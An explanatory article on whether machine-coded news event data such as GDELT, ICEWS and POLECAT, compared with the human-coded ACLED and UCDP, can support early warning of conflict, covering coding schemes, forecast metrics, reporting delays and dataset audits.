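# Can machine-coded event data support AI early warning of geopolitical instability?

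## How news reports become event data and warnings

Event data are structured records of who did what to whom, when and where, usually taken from news reports. One record might describe a protest, a threat, a ceasefire or an air strike. Political scientists first compiled such records by hand during the Cold War. The first two collections, Charles McClelland's World Event Interaction Survey (WEIS) and Edward Azar's Conflict and Peace Data Bank (COPDAB), mostly covered dealings between governments. Schrodt and Yonamine (2012) report in *Automated Coding of Very Large Scale Political Event Data* that people working from paper and microfilm typically coded five to ten events an hour, while a global system takes in 20,000 to 100,000 stories a day. They estimated that even if a filter removed four fifths of the stories, a system taking in 100,000 a day would need a permanent staff of 100 to 400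 coders. Their own program processed about 5,000 sentences a second.

Most of the very large collections are therefore machine-coded, meaning that software reads the text and assigns the codes without a person checking each record. Some smaller, more specialised collections are still human-coded, meaning that trained people read the reports and assign the codes, sometimes with software help. Governments, aid agencies and researchers use both kinds to look for signs of coming unrest or war. Whether machine-coded data is good enough for that depends on how an event becomes a record in the data, and a single sentence can show most of that process.

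### One sentence through a coder

Much machine-coded event data uses the Conflict and Mediation Event Observations (CAMEO) coding scheme. It sorts political acts into 20 numbered categories, running roughly from cooperation to conflict, with more than 200 subtypes. *CAMEO Conflict and Mediation Event Observations Codebook* (Schrodt and Yilmaz, 2007) illustrates most codes with newswire-style sentences, such as this slightly shortened one: "Thousands of Iraqi Kurds demonstrated in Kirkuk on Sunday calling for independence from Iraq."

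An older coding program first identifies the actors by looking up the nouns in an actor dictionary, which maps "Iraqi" to IRQ, the United Nations code for Iraq. Further three-letter elements can specify a role or group, so ISRMIL stands for the Israeli military and LIBOPP for Liberian opposition parties. The program codes the Iraqi Kurds as IRQ plus an element for their ethnic group, and puts them in the source field because they are the ones acting.

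The software then codes the action by matching "demonstrated" to a pattern for code 141 (demonstrate or rally), within category 14 (protest). A fourth digit records the demand: 1411 for a change of leader, 1412 for a change of policy, 1413 for rights, and 1414 for a change of institutions or regime. Schrodt and Yilmaz put calls for independence under 1414 because they see them as demands to change the whole system.

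The target is harder to identify. In a demonstration, it is whoever the crowd is protesting against, and reporters often leave that out. In some cases, the codebook allows the location to be used instead. Here the sentence names Iraq, so the target is IRQ. In another example picked to illustrate the rule, a party threatens to boycott Algeria's elections unless the president steps down. According to a note beneath the example, the president would ideally have been the target.

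Next the program gives each event a score from the Goldstein scale, which assigns each type of event a value between −10 (most hostile) and +10 (most cooperative). The political scientist Joshua Goldstein devised the scale for WEIS. The CAMEO version, in *CAMEO Scale* (Schrodt, 2007), puts every kind of demonstration at −6.5, a riot at −7.5, the use of conventional military force at −10 and the signing of a formal agreement at +8. In an accompanying note, *Draft 0.5B1 of a CAMEO scale* (Schrodt, 2007), Schrodt says he made this version "in an ad hoc manner on a slow afternoon with a deadline approaching", and that he does not much like scaled event data anyway. He adds that an earlier project surveyed experts for better values but their estimates never converged, and that small changes to the values made little difference in his own tests.

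Small changes may be harmless, but mismatched versions can produce the wrong scores. In the 2007 codebook, code 016 means denying responsibility. In the scale file of the same year, 016 means making an empathetic comment and scores +3.4, while denying responsibility is code 127 and scores −5.0. Joining the two files by code number would therefore score a denial of genocide charges as an empathetic comment. The protest codes match in both files, so the Kurdish protest would still score −6.5.

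Date and place come last. Suppose the story ran on Monday 10 March. Older systems generally stamped the event with the day of publication; newer ones work back from the word "Sunday" and write 9 March. For the place, the program looks up "Kirkuk" in a gazetteer, which is a list of place names with coordinates. As late as 2012, Schrodt and Yonamine still listed this as a missing component of their system, and users had to infer the location from the nationality of the actors. The finished record looks something like this:

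| Date | Source | Action | Target | Goldstein | Place |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 March | IRQ + Kurdish group | 1414 | IRQ | −6.5 | Kirkuk, 35.47° N, 44.39° E |

The coded event leaves out the size of the crowd and the fact that the codebook's full sentence attributes the story to witnesses. In a technical note, the UK's Office for National Statistics (ONS) points out that one large dataset using these scores gives a protest by 10 people the same value as a protest by 10,000. That is a serious loss for someone trying to tell a routine rally from the start of an uprising. Software that read the reports more accurately would not fix it, because the coding scheme has no field for crowd size.

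Many forecasters deliberately discard detail. *Generating Politically-Relevant Event Data* (Beieler, 2016) cites earlier forecasting work by Schrodt in favour of collapsing CAMEO into four classes: verbal cooperation, material cooperation, verbal conflict and material conflict. If that is right, confusing code 1412 with 1414 does not harm the forecast, because both fall in the same class, but coding a football match as a battle still does.

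### Dictionaries and trained classifiers

The procedure above is used by a family of programs that began with the Kansas Event Data System (KEDS) in the early 1990s. KEDS worked from Reuters stories and concentrated on the first sentence, where newswires usually put the main facts. Its successor, TABARI, kept this approach. PETRARCH, which replaced TABARI from 2014, first parses the sentence's grammatical structure, which makes it easier to tell who acted on whom. *Socio-political Events of Conflict and Unrest* (Olsen, Simon and colleagues, 2024) traces this history in its survey of the field.

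All three look up phrases in dictionaries that people wrote. Beieler points out that a verb or an actor missing from the dictionary therefore produces no event, however clever the program. The verb dictionaries for CAMEO grew from 1993 to 2016 and still had odd gaps. *Creating Custom Event Data Without Dictionaries* (Halterman, Schrodt and colleagues, 2023) reports that CAMEO has a code for roadside bombings, 1833, but the open-source dictionary contained no phrase that would trigger it. The absence of roadside bombings from data built on that dictionary is therefore not evidence that none occurred.

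Dictionaries also handle context poorly. Halterman and colleagues give the example of "rolled into town", which describes aid if the subject is a relief convoy and an occupation if it is a column of tanks. A phrase list can distinguish the two only if someone anticipated both. But dictionaries are fast and easy to inspect, and they always produce the same codes from the same text. They can be sufficient for a narrow project with a few known armed groups.

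A trained classifier learns its rules from examples. People label a few thousand stories, and a statistical model adjusts itself until it reproduces their labels, then labels new stories. Halterman and colleagues built a coder that works this way and uses a newer scheme, PLOVER, in place of CAMEO. It would classify the Kirkuk story as PROTEST, using at most roughly the first 450 words. A second model identifies the form of protest, in this case a demonstration rather than a riot or a hunger strike, and others identify the context, such as corruption or the environment. To fill in the remaining fields, the software sends a question-answering model questions such as "Who held a demonstration?" and "Where was the demonstration held?" It then matches named people and organisations to their Wikipedia articles and places to a gazetteer, and finally assigns each actor a role such as government,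 military or civilian.

Because the model was trained beforehand on a large amount of ordinary English, it can handle synonyms and clumsy translations that a phrase list would miss. It also gives each classification a score, where a dictionary gives only a match or no match, so the operators can choose how strict to be. The classifiers tend to find too many events, so Halterman and colleagues kept only cases above the 90th percentile of scores, then used keyword filters to remove false hits.

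Changing the coding software also changes the trends that appear in the data. The new software often records that police or troops mobilised when a story mentions only that police dispersed a crowd. The inference is sensible, since police must mobilise before they can disperse a crowd, but the older dictionary system recorded a mobilisation only when the story stated it explicitly, and so rarely did. A forecaster who joined the two series would see a jump in mobilisations even if the real number had not changed. This is measurement drift, a change in recorded counts caused by changes in sources, software or reporting rather than in events. The latest option, large language models that code from written instructions, carries the same risk.

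### The main datasets

A machine-coded dataset combines a coder, a coding scheme and a source pool (the news outlets it draws on). The three best-known global datasets are GDELT, ICEWS and POLECAT. GDELT and ICEWS share a coding scheme, CAMEO, but draw on different sources. POLECAT introduced a new coder and scheme.

Kalev Leetaru created GDELT, the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone, with Philip Schrodt and others. Its event records go back to 1979 and use CAMEO. The original version ran news text through TABARI and updated daily. Version 2.0, launched in February 2015, updates every 15 minutes and includes stories machine-translated from 65 languages. Besides the fields in the Kirkuk record, it stores how many articles mention an event and how positive or negative their wording is. According to Olsen and colleagues, GDELT is about ten times the size of ICEWS, the next dataset,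 partly because it is less strict about what it includes. The GDELT Project's *Querying, Analyzing and Downloading* page describes all of the data as free to download and the 15-minute feed as live. The page is undated, but anyone planning to depend on the feed can check the newest file's timestamp to see whether it is still updating.

ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, began in 2008 as a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, and Lockheed Martin developed it. It was meant for forecasting from the start, and its event data were inputs to the models. The data used CAMEO categories and came from both international and regional news sources.

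Its successor, POLECAT, uses the trained classifiers and the PLOVER scheme described above. The CIA-funded Political Instability Task Force, a research effort, sponsored the coding work. According to Scarborough's *POLECAT Documentation*, the dataset draws on more than a thousand sources in seven languages, with hourly updates and weekly public releases. That catalogue entry is also undated, so the same check applies. The public records start in 2018, although Halterman and colleagues described a dataset reaching back to 2010. Eight years is a short history for a model that needs to learn from rare events.

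Two human-coded datasets are the usual alternatives to machine-coded data. Testers also often use them as reference data, meaning data they treat as correct when judging another dataset. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program (UCDP), at Uppsala University in Sweden, records only lethal violence. The UCDP (2017) codebook defines an event in its georeferenced dataset as an incident in which an organised actor uses armed force against another organised actor or against civilians, directly causing at least one death. Specialists on each region read the news every month and enter what they find. The dataset is still updated, and version 26.1 covers 1 January 1989 to 31 December 2025, according to its codebook.

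ACLED (Armed Conflict Location & Event Data) started in 2005 as part of Clionadh Raleigh's doctoral research on African states. It is now a US-registered non-profit that publishes weekly and has researchers around the world, who draw on local partners as well as the press. ACLED's *Armed Conflict Location & Event Data Codebook* covers battles, explosions and remote violence, violence against civilians, riots and protests, with subtypes such as peaceful protests and protests in which the authorities used excessive force. Coverage begins in 1997 for Africa, 2018 for Latin America and 2020 for the United States, and extends to the whole world only from the early 2020s. Adding up events without accounting for these dates makes the world appear steadily more violent as ACLED adds countries.

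The datasets would record the march in Kirkuk differently. GDELT and ICEWS would code it as 1414, perhaps several times. POLECAT would code it as a PROTEST and ACLED as a peaceful protest. UCDP would leave it out because nobody died.

### What a warning has to contain

An early warning gives the probability that conflict will start where there was none (onset), or that an existing conflict will get worse (escalation), in a given place during a given period. People can later check a warning such as "a 12 percent chance that armed conflict begins in this province within three months." The period must also be long enough for people to act. An embassy may need days to get its staff out, while an aid agency moving food by road may need months.

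A map of yesterday's protests describes the present or very recent past, whereas a forecast predicts what will happen next. The map can be valuable to people who would otherwise hear of the protests late or not at all. The two are often mixed up in practice; the GDELT Project suggests its daily files for "watchboarding, forecasting, early warning, alert services" in a single list. But a description is judged against what has already happened, and a forecast against what happens afterwards. An accurate count of protests may therefore predict nothing, while a rough one may predict rather well.

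A small example with invented numbers can illustrate the usual measures. Suppose a system estimates the probability that conflict will begin in each of ten provinces over the next three months, and sends an alert for every province at 35 percent or more.

| Province | Forecast | Alert? | Did conflict begin? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | yes | yes |
| B | 60% | yes | no |
| C | 50% | yes | yes |
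| D | 40% | yes | no |
| E | 30% | no | no |
| F | 20% | no | yes |
| G | 15% | no | no |
| H | 10% | no | no |
| I | 5% | no | no |
| J | 2% | no | no |

The base rate is the share of all cases in which the outcome occurs, here 3 in 10, or 30 percent. Precision is the share of alerts that were correct, 2 out of 4, or 0.50. Recall is the share of real onsets that the system warned of, 2 out of 3, or 0.67. Improving one often worsens the other. Lowering the alert threshold to 20 percent would catch the onset in province F and bring recall to 1, but it would also add a false alarm in E. F1 combines precision and recall as twice their product divided by their sum, which is 0.57 here. It falls sharply if either one is low.

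Unlike these measures, AUC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) also takes into account how the forecasts rank provinces on the same side of the bar. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen province where conflict began had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen one where it did not. The table has 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the forecasts order 17 of them correctly, for an AUC of 0.81. Guessing gives about 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

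Accuracy, the share of all predictions that were right, is 7 out of 10. A system that never sent an alert would also score 7 out of 10, so conflict forecasters pay little attention to accuracy.

A base rate of 30 percent is also generous. If only 30 of 1,000 provinces had onsets, and the system still caught two thirds of them and raised false alarms in two sevenths of the quiet provinces, it would send about 297 alerts, of which 20 would be correct. Precision would drop from 50 percent to about 7 percent, while recall and AUC would stay the same. An AUC quoted without the base rate therefore gives a user very little idea of what share of alerts will be correct.

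Precision and recall can describe the event records as well as the alerts. For records, precision is the share that are correct, and recall is the share of real events that the dataset includes. A forecast can have good recall even if the coder supplying its data has poor recall, and vice versa, so readers of a paper on event data need to know whether these terms refer to the records or the alerts.

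### From event to alert

The whole route has six stages:

event → report → record → count → forecast → alert

In a hypothetical province, three villages hold protests one week, and no outlet in the source pool sends a reporter. The next week there is one demonstration, in the provincial capital, where a newswire has a correspondent. The wire runs the story and five newspapers reprint it.

Coverage bias, the systematic difference in which real events the news reports, enters between event and report, and has already left the three villages out of the data. Coding errors enter between report and record. For example, a football preview that promises a "battle" between two sides, a kind of story that often caused errors in early systems, is coded as an armed clash with a score of −10. Duplication begins with reprints and inflates the count, here turning one demonstration into six. The province's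 count therefore rises from zero events to seven, including a clash that never took place, while real protests fell from three to one. A model trained on past cases in which such jumps came before violence raises its probability from 4 percent to 15 percent. This is above the alert threshold of 10 percent, so the system sends a message.

The later stages also have faults. Every forecasting model leaves things out, and few include a proper economic forecast. Some of what happens in politics is also due to chance. Schrodt and Yonamine therefore argue that coding error need not be the largest problem, and that the selection of news misleads human experts as well as software. They built the coder, so they had some reason to see it that way, but their point about the news is hard to dispute, because someone who read those six stories perfectly would still know nothing about the villages. They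 also partly defend the duplicates. Editors repeat what they think is important, so repetition may be informative, and the five reprints that inflate a count of protests could improve the forecast.

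## Choosing between machine-coded and human-coded data

Machine-coded data can arrive within hours, cover threats and diplomacy as well as violence, and cost little extra when the volume of news grows. Human-coded data take longer and usually cover fewer kinds of event, but a trained reader is much less likely than a machine to record a clash that never happened. Forecasters also need data that are collected and coded consistently over time, so that they don't mistake changes in method for changes in events.

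Human coding is expensive. ACLED has a team of more than 200 people. *Assessing Challenges* (Hart 2025), by ACLED's head of global data collection, reports that the organization uses over 3,000 sources in more than 80 languages, and lists cost and timeliness among its main difficulties. Human coding also doesn't guarantee continuity. A partner that supplied about 65 percent of ACLED's events in Benin dropped out in June 2025. ACLED now uses software to collect and tag some reports, so human and machine coding are not entirely separate.

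GDELT is free to everyone, but ACLED, which has to pay human coders, limits access by account type. Open accounts get only aggregated data, research accounts get individual events after a lag, and partner accounts get them weekly. A university team could build a good model on ACLED data but be unable to get the recent events needed to run it.

### Matching the data to the forecast

UCDP records only deadly events, so ACLED is the human-coded option for forecasting next week's protests. According to ACLED's *Use & Access* page, African events from Saturday to Friday go online the following Monday, so a Saturday protest can take nine days to appear. Some accounts also get a Thursday update, and a few places have daily data. POLECAT's public files are weekly too, so GDELT is the only one of these datasets that gives the general public data on the past few days. A reasonable design would use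 GDELT for the most recent days and ACLED's protest records as the outcome to predict.

UCDP is the better choice for forecasting battle deaths over the next quarter. It gives a low, a best and a high estimate of deaths for every event, whereas GDELT has no field for deaths. UCDP's main event dataset comes out once a year, but the *UCDP Candidate Events Dataset Codebook* (Högbladh, 2026) describes a preliminary monthly version, which UCDP extracts on the 20th of each month. A delay of a few weeks does fairly little harm to a three-month forecast. The death counts are uncertain, though, and *The underreported death toll of wars* (Vesco, Randahl and colleagues, 2026) uses a survey of UCDP's own coders to estimate how much the counts understate deaths.

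Neither ACLED nor UCDP sets out to record verbal threats between governments, so tracking them calls for machine-coded data. *Introducing ICBe* presents a dataset built from accounts of international crises, including the Cuban Missile Crisis and the 2014 crisis in Crimea and Donbas, and reports better precision and recall than existing datasets. Such accounts can help test a system that looks for threats, but they cannot supply current events because scholars write them after the crisis.

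### The dispute between ACLED and UCDP

Human-coded datasets can differ sharply on the same country, just as GDELT and ICEWS do. In a 2023 paper, ACLED's founder Clionadh Raleigh, with Roudabeh Kishi and Andrew Linke, compared those two datasets with the human-coded ACLED and UCDP. They argued that a dataset's scope, sources and coding rules determine which country looks most violent. Their leading example was Mexico in 2021, where ACLED recorded 6,739 civilian deaths and UCDP, by their reading, only 28. They attributed the gap to UCDP's definitions, which they thought unsuited to killings by unnamed gangs.

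UCDP's definitions are narrower. UCDP covers fighting that involves a state, fighting between other organised groups, and deliberate killing of civilians by an organised group, which it calls one-sided violence. A conflict generally has to cause at least 25 deaths in a calendar year to qualify. UCDP's director, Öberg, replied in *Measurement Sophistry* (2025) that the figure of 28 covers only one-sided violence. UCDP's full count for Mexico was almost 19,000 deaths, of which it identified 110 as civilians and 262 as gang members. It listed the rest as unknown because the sources did not identify them.

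| Mexico, 2021 | ACLED | UCDP |
|---|---|---|
| All deaths from the violence it covers | about 8,320 | almost 19,000 |
| Deaths identified as civilian | 6,739 | 110 |

Öberg calculated the ACLED total from the 2023 article, which reported that civilians made up 81 percent of the deaths. Mexico therefore looks more than twice as deadly in UCDP's data as in ACLED's, but far more dangerous for civilians in ACLED's. His correction explains the gap but doesn't remove it, and an analyst who filters UCDP's data for civilian deaths will still see a tiny number. The analyst has to read the "unknown" column alongside the civilian column to use the civilian count safely.

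In a second, weaker example, Raleigh and her co-authors wrote that UCDP had no record of violence by Pokot militias in Kenya. Öberg found nine conflicts between the Pokot and other ethnic groups in UCDP's data for 1997 to 2020, with more than twice as many deaths as ACLED had recorded. But he accepts that ACLED includes some violence outside UCDP's scope, such as killings in the Philippine government's anti-drug campaign and the assassination of mayors in Madagascar. Someone trying to warn of election violence would want those killings in the data.

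The two sides also disagree about whether definitions should change. Raleigh and her co-authors think a fixed definition misses new forms of violence. Öberg answers that nobody can measure a trend if the definition keeps changing. For forecasting, Öberg's argument is stronger, because a model trained on old counts needs new counts that measure the same thing. A dataset can still add a category for a new form of violence, as long as users can exclude that category.

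Öberg and Yilmaz (2025) re-examined the same cases in *Measurement issues in conflict event data*. They attribute most of the differences to secondary coding rules, standards for judging sources, and misrepresentation of UCDP's data, rather than to sourcing or inclusion thresholds. The treatment of unidentified victims in Mexico looks like one of these secondary coding rules. If Öberg and Yilmaz are right, the 2023 article was wrong about several causes but right that coding choices can change which country looks worst.

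Everyone in this exchange has a stake in it, because Raleigh founded ACLED and Öberg and Yilmaz work for UCDP. Öberg criticizes the 2023 article for using ACLED as its standard instead of an independent record of what happened, but he has no such record for Mexico or Kenya either. He cites one independent check, in which Mihai Croicu and Kristine Eck compared ACLED with the logs of UN peacekeepers in Darfur and found no overlap in the troop movements recorded. This result is poor support for using ACLED to judge how well software detects troop movements.

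The article by Raleigh and her co-authors also dismissed machine-coded data as a measure of conflict, and Öberg's reply did not address that part. The dispute still affects tests of such data, because the measured precision depends on the choice of reference data. If software correctly records a clash in which nobody died, a tester using UCDP would mark the record as false, while one using ACLED could mark it as true.

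### Which events arrive late

Human coding also introduces a reporting delay, the time between an event and its first appearance in a dataset. *Assessing Reporting Delays in ACLED Conflict Event Data* (Razakason, Racek and colleagues, 2026) measures this delay for African events by comparing copies of ACLED's data, downloaded every Sunday from 30 June 2024 to 1 June 2025, to identify newly added events. The 30 June copy contained 445 events for the week beginning 17 June 2024, and by late December the count for that week had risen to 870.

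More than half of all events appeared in ACLED within two weeks. Some took years, often because ACLED had added a new source and entered its old reports all at once. On one day in January 2025, ACLED entered 3,901 events in South Sudan that were more than 40 weeks old, all from one source. Razakason and colleagues removed the largest of these batches and studied delays of up to 20 weeks.

They used a survival model, a method that medical researchers use to study how long patients live. Here "survival" means that an event is still missing from the data. For each week *t*, the model estimates the probability *π* that a missing event will now appear:

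*π* = 1 − exp(−exp(*η*))

The term *η* adds up the effects of the week, the type of event, and conditions such as the country's population, censorship and earlier death toll. Suppose an event that is still missing has a 50 percent chance of arriving in the first week, 30 percent in the second and 20 percent in the third. The share still missing after three weeks is 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.28, so 72 percent of events have arrived.

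Reports of protests arrive soonest, perhaps because organisers seek publicity. In the raw figures, reports of battles also arrive early, while those of explosions and remote violence arrive late. After the model adjusts for conditions in each country, battles and violence against civilians are the slowest to be reported. Battles may appear faster in the raw figures because many occur where something else, such as a high death toll, speeds up reporting. A forecaster correcting an Africa-wide count by event type alone should therefore use the raw pattern, since the adjusted one applies only when the calculation also includes the other conditions.

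Deadlier events tend to enter the data sooner, as do events in democracies. Missing events appeared at a rate about 19 percent higher in democracies than in closed autocracies, which hold no meaningful elections. In electoral autocracies, whose elections are not free and fair, the rate was about 19 percent lower than in closed ones. Reporting was faster where governments censored less, but slower where the media censored themselves less. Razakason and colleagues suggest that heavy self-censorship may keep some events out of the news altogether. Those events never enter the data, so they are not counted as late, and a country with short delays may still have a great deal of unreported violence.

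Reporting delays also depend on local conditions. In Sudan, reporting was concentrated in the first five weeks, while in Cameroon a missing event was most likely to appear around week 13. ACLED lists some causes of delay, including UN mission reports from the Central African Republic, which arrive about six months late, and data from a Brazilian partner, which take one to three months.

### Estimating the events still to come

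Because the latest weeks are incomplete, a chart of raw ACLED counts tends to fall at the end even when violence is steady. A model that treats those counts as complete could miss an escalation. Nowcasting estimates the full current count from the events recorded so far. Statisticians did this with late case reports during the COVID-19 pandemic, and Razakason and colleagues present their study as groundwork for doing the same with conflict data.

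The simplest nowcast multiplies a recent week's event count by the ratio at which an earlier week's count grew. The count for the week of 17 June grew from 445 events to 870, a ratio of about 1.96. If a new release has 500 events for a week that ended equally recently, the eventual total would be about 500 × 870 ÷ 445, or 978. A week that ended a month ago needs a smaller ratio, because more of its events have already arrived. One week is very little evidence, so a working system would average the ratios from many past weeks and give a range.

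Even a well-estimated ratio can mislead when deadly events enter the data sooner than others. The totals below are real for the June week, but the split between deadly and other events is invented.

| Events | In the 30 June release | In December | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadly | 136 | 170 | 1.25 |
| Other | 309 | 700 | 2.27 |
| All | 445 | 870 | 1.96 |

Suppose that the 500 events in the new release include 200 deadly ones. The single ratio turns these 200 into 391, while the ratio for deadly events gives 250. The other 300 events become about 680, for a total of 930. The single ratio is therefore only about 5 percent too high for all events, but more than 50 percent too high for deadly ones, and someone forecasting battle deaths would see a surge that the correction had created. Uncorrected data would make the newest week look unusually lethal too, because deadly events make up 31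 percent of the first release in the table but only 20 percent of the December count.

Separate ratios for each country and type of event would help, but small countries have too few events to estimate the ratios well. The ratios also go out of date. ACLED now gets some of its Cameroon data from local networks with a two-week delay, so a correction based on the pattern in 2024 and 2025 may no longer fit.

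### Does speed make up for the errors?

Machine coding shortens only the time between publishing a report and recording the event. Many of ACLED's late events come from partners and monitoring groups whose findings may never appear in the news. A machine coder would not have found all 870 events on 30 June and might never have found some of them. Razakason and colleagues did not compare ACLED with a machine-coded feed, so their study cannot show how many late events faster coding would have caught.

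The effect of coding errors depends partly on how steady they are. If a coding system records 130 protests for every 100 real ones every week, a doubling of protests still shows up as a doubling. But if it records 300 for the same number of real protests when foreign reporters arrive, the data will show a surge that did not happen. Users of the data cannot tell these cases apart from an error rate averaged over a year.

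When forecasting next week's protests, it can be worth accepting a good deal of consistent error to get data sooner, because a week missing from slower data may contain the events that matter. This is probably not worthwhile when forecasting battle deaths over the next quarter, since UCDP's monthly data are recent enough and count the deaths directly. A system can also use both kinds of data, taking the last two or three weeks from a machine-coded feed and older weeks from ACLED, then comparing the two once ACLED's counts have filled in. After a year or so, its operators would know how often a jump in the machine-coded data turned out to be real.

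### Saving each release

That comparison requires a copy of the data as they stood on each day. ACLED overwrites records when details change, and deletes or merges others. ACLED (2023) sets no limit on how far back events may be revised within its coverage period. ACLED's *Data update* (2025) reports one revision that added 4,603 events in Israel and Palestine, dated from January 2018 to October 2023. Anyone who uses ACLED's current data to test how well a model would have predicted events in early 2023 will be giving it information that was not in the data at the time, which may well make the model look more accurate than it would have been.

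Any edit to an ACLED record replaces its date stamp, so the stamps are not enough to reconstruct an earlier release. ACLED advises against regularly downloading the full dataset and recommends fetching only the changes. This is efficient for users who want the best current account of past events, but applying the changes overwrites the earlier version. A forecaster can instead keep one dated full copy and store each week's new, changed and deleted records separately, which is enough to rebuild any release since that copy.

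UCDP makes this easier by numbering its monthly releases and keeping them available from 2018 onwards, with worldwide coverage since late 2020. Its annual dataset can mislead a model in a less obvious way. Högbladh explains that it includes a pair of opponents' less deadly years only if the pair has reached 25 deaths in at least one year. Suppose two new rebel groups each fight the army, and ten people die in each conflict. If one conflict then grows into a war and the other ends, the dataset will include the ten early deaths from the first and omit the ten from the second. A model trained on it will therefore learn that small new conflicts nearly always become large ones. Training on the monthly releases avoids this error because they include events regardless of the annual threshold, but they cover only a few years.

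## Checking how many coded events are real

A saved copy of a dataset also lets an auditor check how many of its records are accurate. The auditor draws a sample of records, reads the news reports behind them, and decides whether each record describes a real event in the right place and on the right date. Machine-coded data need this check more than human-coded data because nobody reads the records before they reach the forecasting model.

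### Kinds of coding error

| Error | What the story contains | What the software records |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong actor | "Militants attacked U.S. soldiers in Syria" | US soldiers attack militants |
| Wrong action | "The prime minister attacked his opponent in the debate" | A physical attack |
| Wrong place | A story filed from Beijing about a strike in Guangdong province | A strike in Beijing |
| Past event coded as new | "The protest was similar to one in December" | Two protests in March |
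| Planned event coded as done | "The union will march on parliament on Friday" | A march that has taken place |
| Denied event coded as done | "The army denied shelling the village" | The army shells the village |

In *Measurement of event data from text*, Brandt and Sianan (2025) discuss the sentences about the militants and the prime minister. Lee, Liu and Ward (2016) report in *Lost in Space* that ICEWS placed the Guangdong strike in Beijing. The December protest comes from another story they examined. The union and the army are invented.

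The harm an error does depends on what data the model uses. Recording a Guangdong strike in Beijing doesn't affect a national forecast for China, but it distorts a forecast for either place. Reversing attacker and victim leaves the total number of clashes unchanged, but gives wrong counts to a model that treats government and rebel attacks separately. A report of a march planned for next Friday is useful, but if the software records the march as already held and then records it again when it happens, it counts one protest twice. Denials are harder to handle because an army may well deny a shelling that took place, but the story supports recording an accusation, not an attack.

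Accuracy on one field is a poor guide to how many whole records are right. If a coder gets each of four fields (source, action, target and place) right 80 percent of the time, and the errors are independent, only 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41 percent, of its records are right in all four. One mistake can also count against two categories. When software codes the prime minister's words as a physical attack, the error lowers recall for verbal conflict and precision for material conflict.

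### How far the datasets agree

An auditor can compare one dataset's counts with another's before reading any stories. In *Growing pains for global monitoring of societal events* (*Science*, 2016), Wang, Kennedy and colleagues compared protest counts from four datasets. GDELT and ICEWS were fully automated. The non-profit MITRE Corporation had coded the Gold Standard Report (GSR) by hand since 2011, using local and international newswires in Latin America. SPEED, from the University of Illinois, combined software with human coders.

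A correlation of 1 means two series of counts rise and fall exactly together, and 0 means a rise in one gives no indication of a rise in the other. The correlations below are averages across Latin America. For SPEED, a match means both datasets recorded a protest on the same day.

| Datasets compared | Result |
|---|---|
| GDELT and GSR | correlation of 0.222 |
| ICEWS and GSR | correlation of 0.229 |
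| GDELT and ICEWS | correlation of 0.317 |
| SPEED and GDELT | 17.2% of records match |
| SPEED and ICEWS | 10.3% of records match |

These figures are low. A straight-line fit between GDELT and the GSR accounts for about 5 percent of the variation in either series, which is the square of their correlation.

Agreement improved when Wang and colleagues compared weekly or monthly counts instead of daily ones. Dating errors probably explain some of this. If one dataset puts a march on Monday and another puts it on Tuesday, their counts differ on both days but match for the week. Agreement was also better for countries that the Western press covers more often, such as Brazil, and during large waves of protest. Both GDELT and ICEWS recorded the rise in Venezuelan protests in January 2014. Consistent with this, Hoffmann, Santos and colleagues (2022), in *Lifting the Veil on the Use of Big Data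 News Repositories*, cite a correlation of 0.84 between GDELT's and ICEWS's daily protest counts for Egypt, over a year of heavy mobilisation that began in November 2011.

This is a problem for early warning, because the datasets agree most when a wave of protest is too large to miss and least on the small, scattered protests that might come before it.

A low correlation between two datasets does not show which one is wrong, or even that either is. The GSR was designed to record local events, while ICEWS was designed to record strategic dealings, often between states, so ICEWS might reasonably omit a neighbourhood protest. A high correlation does not prove that both datasets are right, because two programs can misread the same wire story in the same way. To find out whether the coded events are real, someone has to check them against the original stories.

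### Reading the stories behind GDELT's protests

GDELT has supplied web links for most of its events since its launch in April 2013, and Wang and colleagues used these links to audit its protest records up to 2 July 2014.

| Stage of the audit | Records |
|---|---|
| All protest records | 431,549 |
| Records with a working link | 344,481 |
| Unique records left after filtering by keyword and date | 113,932 |
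| Records that a trained classifier accepted as actual protests | about 56,400 (49.5% of those left) |

Human coders who read 1,000 records got roughly the same result as the classifier. So even after the filters had removed the duplicates and the most obvious mistakes, about half of the remaining records did not describe a protest.

Wang and colleagues also report that only 21 percent of GDELT's valid links pointed to a true protest, a lower figure that Hoffmann and colleagues repeat. The other numbers in Wang and colleagues' article give 16 percent (56,400 accepted records out of 344,481 with working links). The figure would be 21 percent if the 344,481 records shared about 269,000 different links. This is possible because one story can generate several records, but the article does not give the number of links. Either way, the accepted records exclude duplicates as well as false records,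 so the 21 percent does not mean that 79 percent of GDELT's protest records described no protest.

ICEWS did better, with about 80 percent of its keyword-filtered events judged to be protests. Wang and colleagues add that it was still vulnerable to duplicates, and put "<20% of the recorded events" in brackets. That could be the share of events that were duplicates or the share that were unique. Out of 1,000 records, the first reading leaves more than 800 distinct events and the second leaves fewer than 200, so the figure can't be used in a calculation.

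These results are now history. The GDELT records in the audit predate Version 2.0, and POLECAT has replaced ICEWS.

Hoffmann and colleagues audited the newer version of GDELT. They extracted 379,747 protest records from 2015 to 2020 for Denmark, Germany, Hungary, Italy, Romania and the United Kingdom, and drew 1,000 at random. Four coders then read every story they could find about each one, using the Internet Archive when links no longer worked. They confirmed 448 of the 1,000. Allowing for the size of the sample, GDELT's precision for these countries was probably between 42 and 48 percent.

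That is close to the 49.5 percent from the earlier audit, but the two figures measure different things. Hoffmann and colleagues used a stricter test, rejecting real protests if GDELT had the wrong place or date, but they sampled the raw records, while Wang and colleagues had already filtered theirs. The similarity is therefore poor evidence that GDELT's accuracy stayed the same.

Many of the false records had nothing to do with protest. Others placed real protests in the wrong country, and GDELT put many Hong Kong protests in the UK. Hoffmann and colleagues tried to train software to pick out the false records from GDELT's own fields, such as the tone of the coverage and the number of articles, and it failed. They took this as a sign that the errors were not systematic, which would allow reliable comparisons across time and place even though the counts were wrong. But the software could have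 missed a pattern that those fields don't capture, and the misplaced Hong Kong protests are one such pattern. The mass protests there in 2019 could have appeared in the data as a surge of unrest in Britain.

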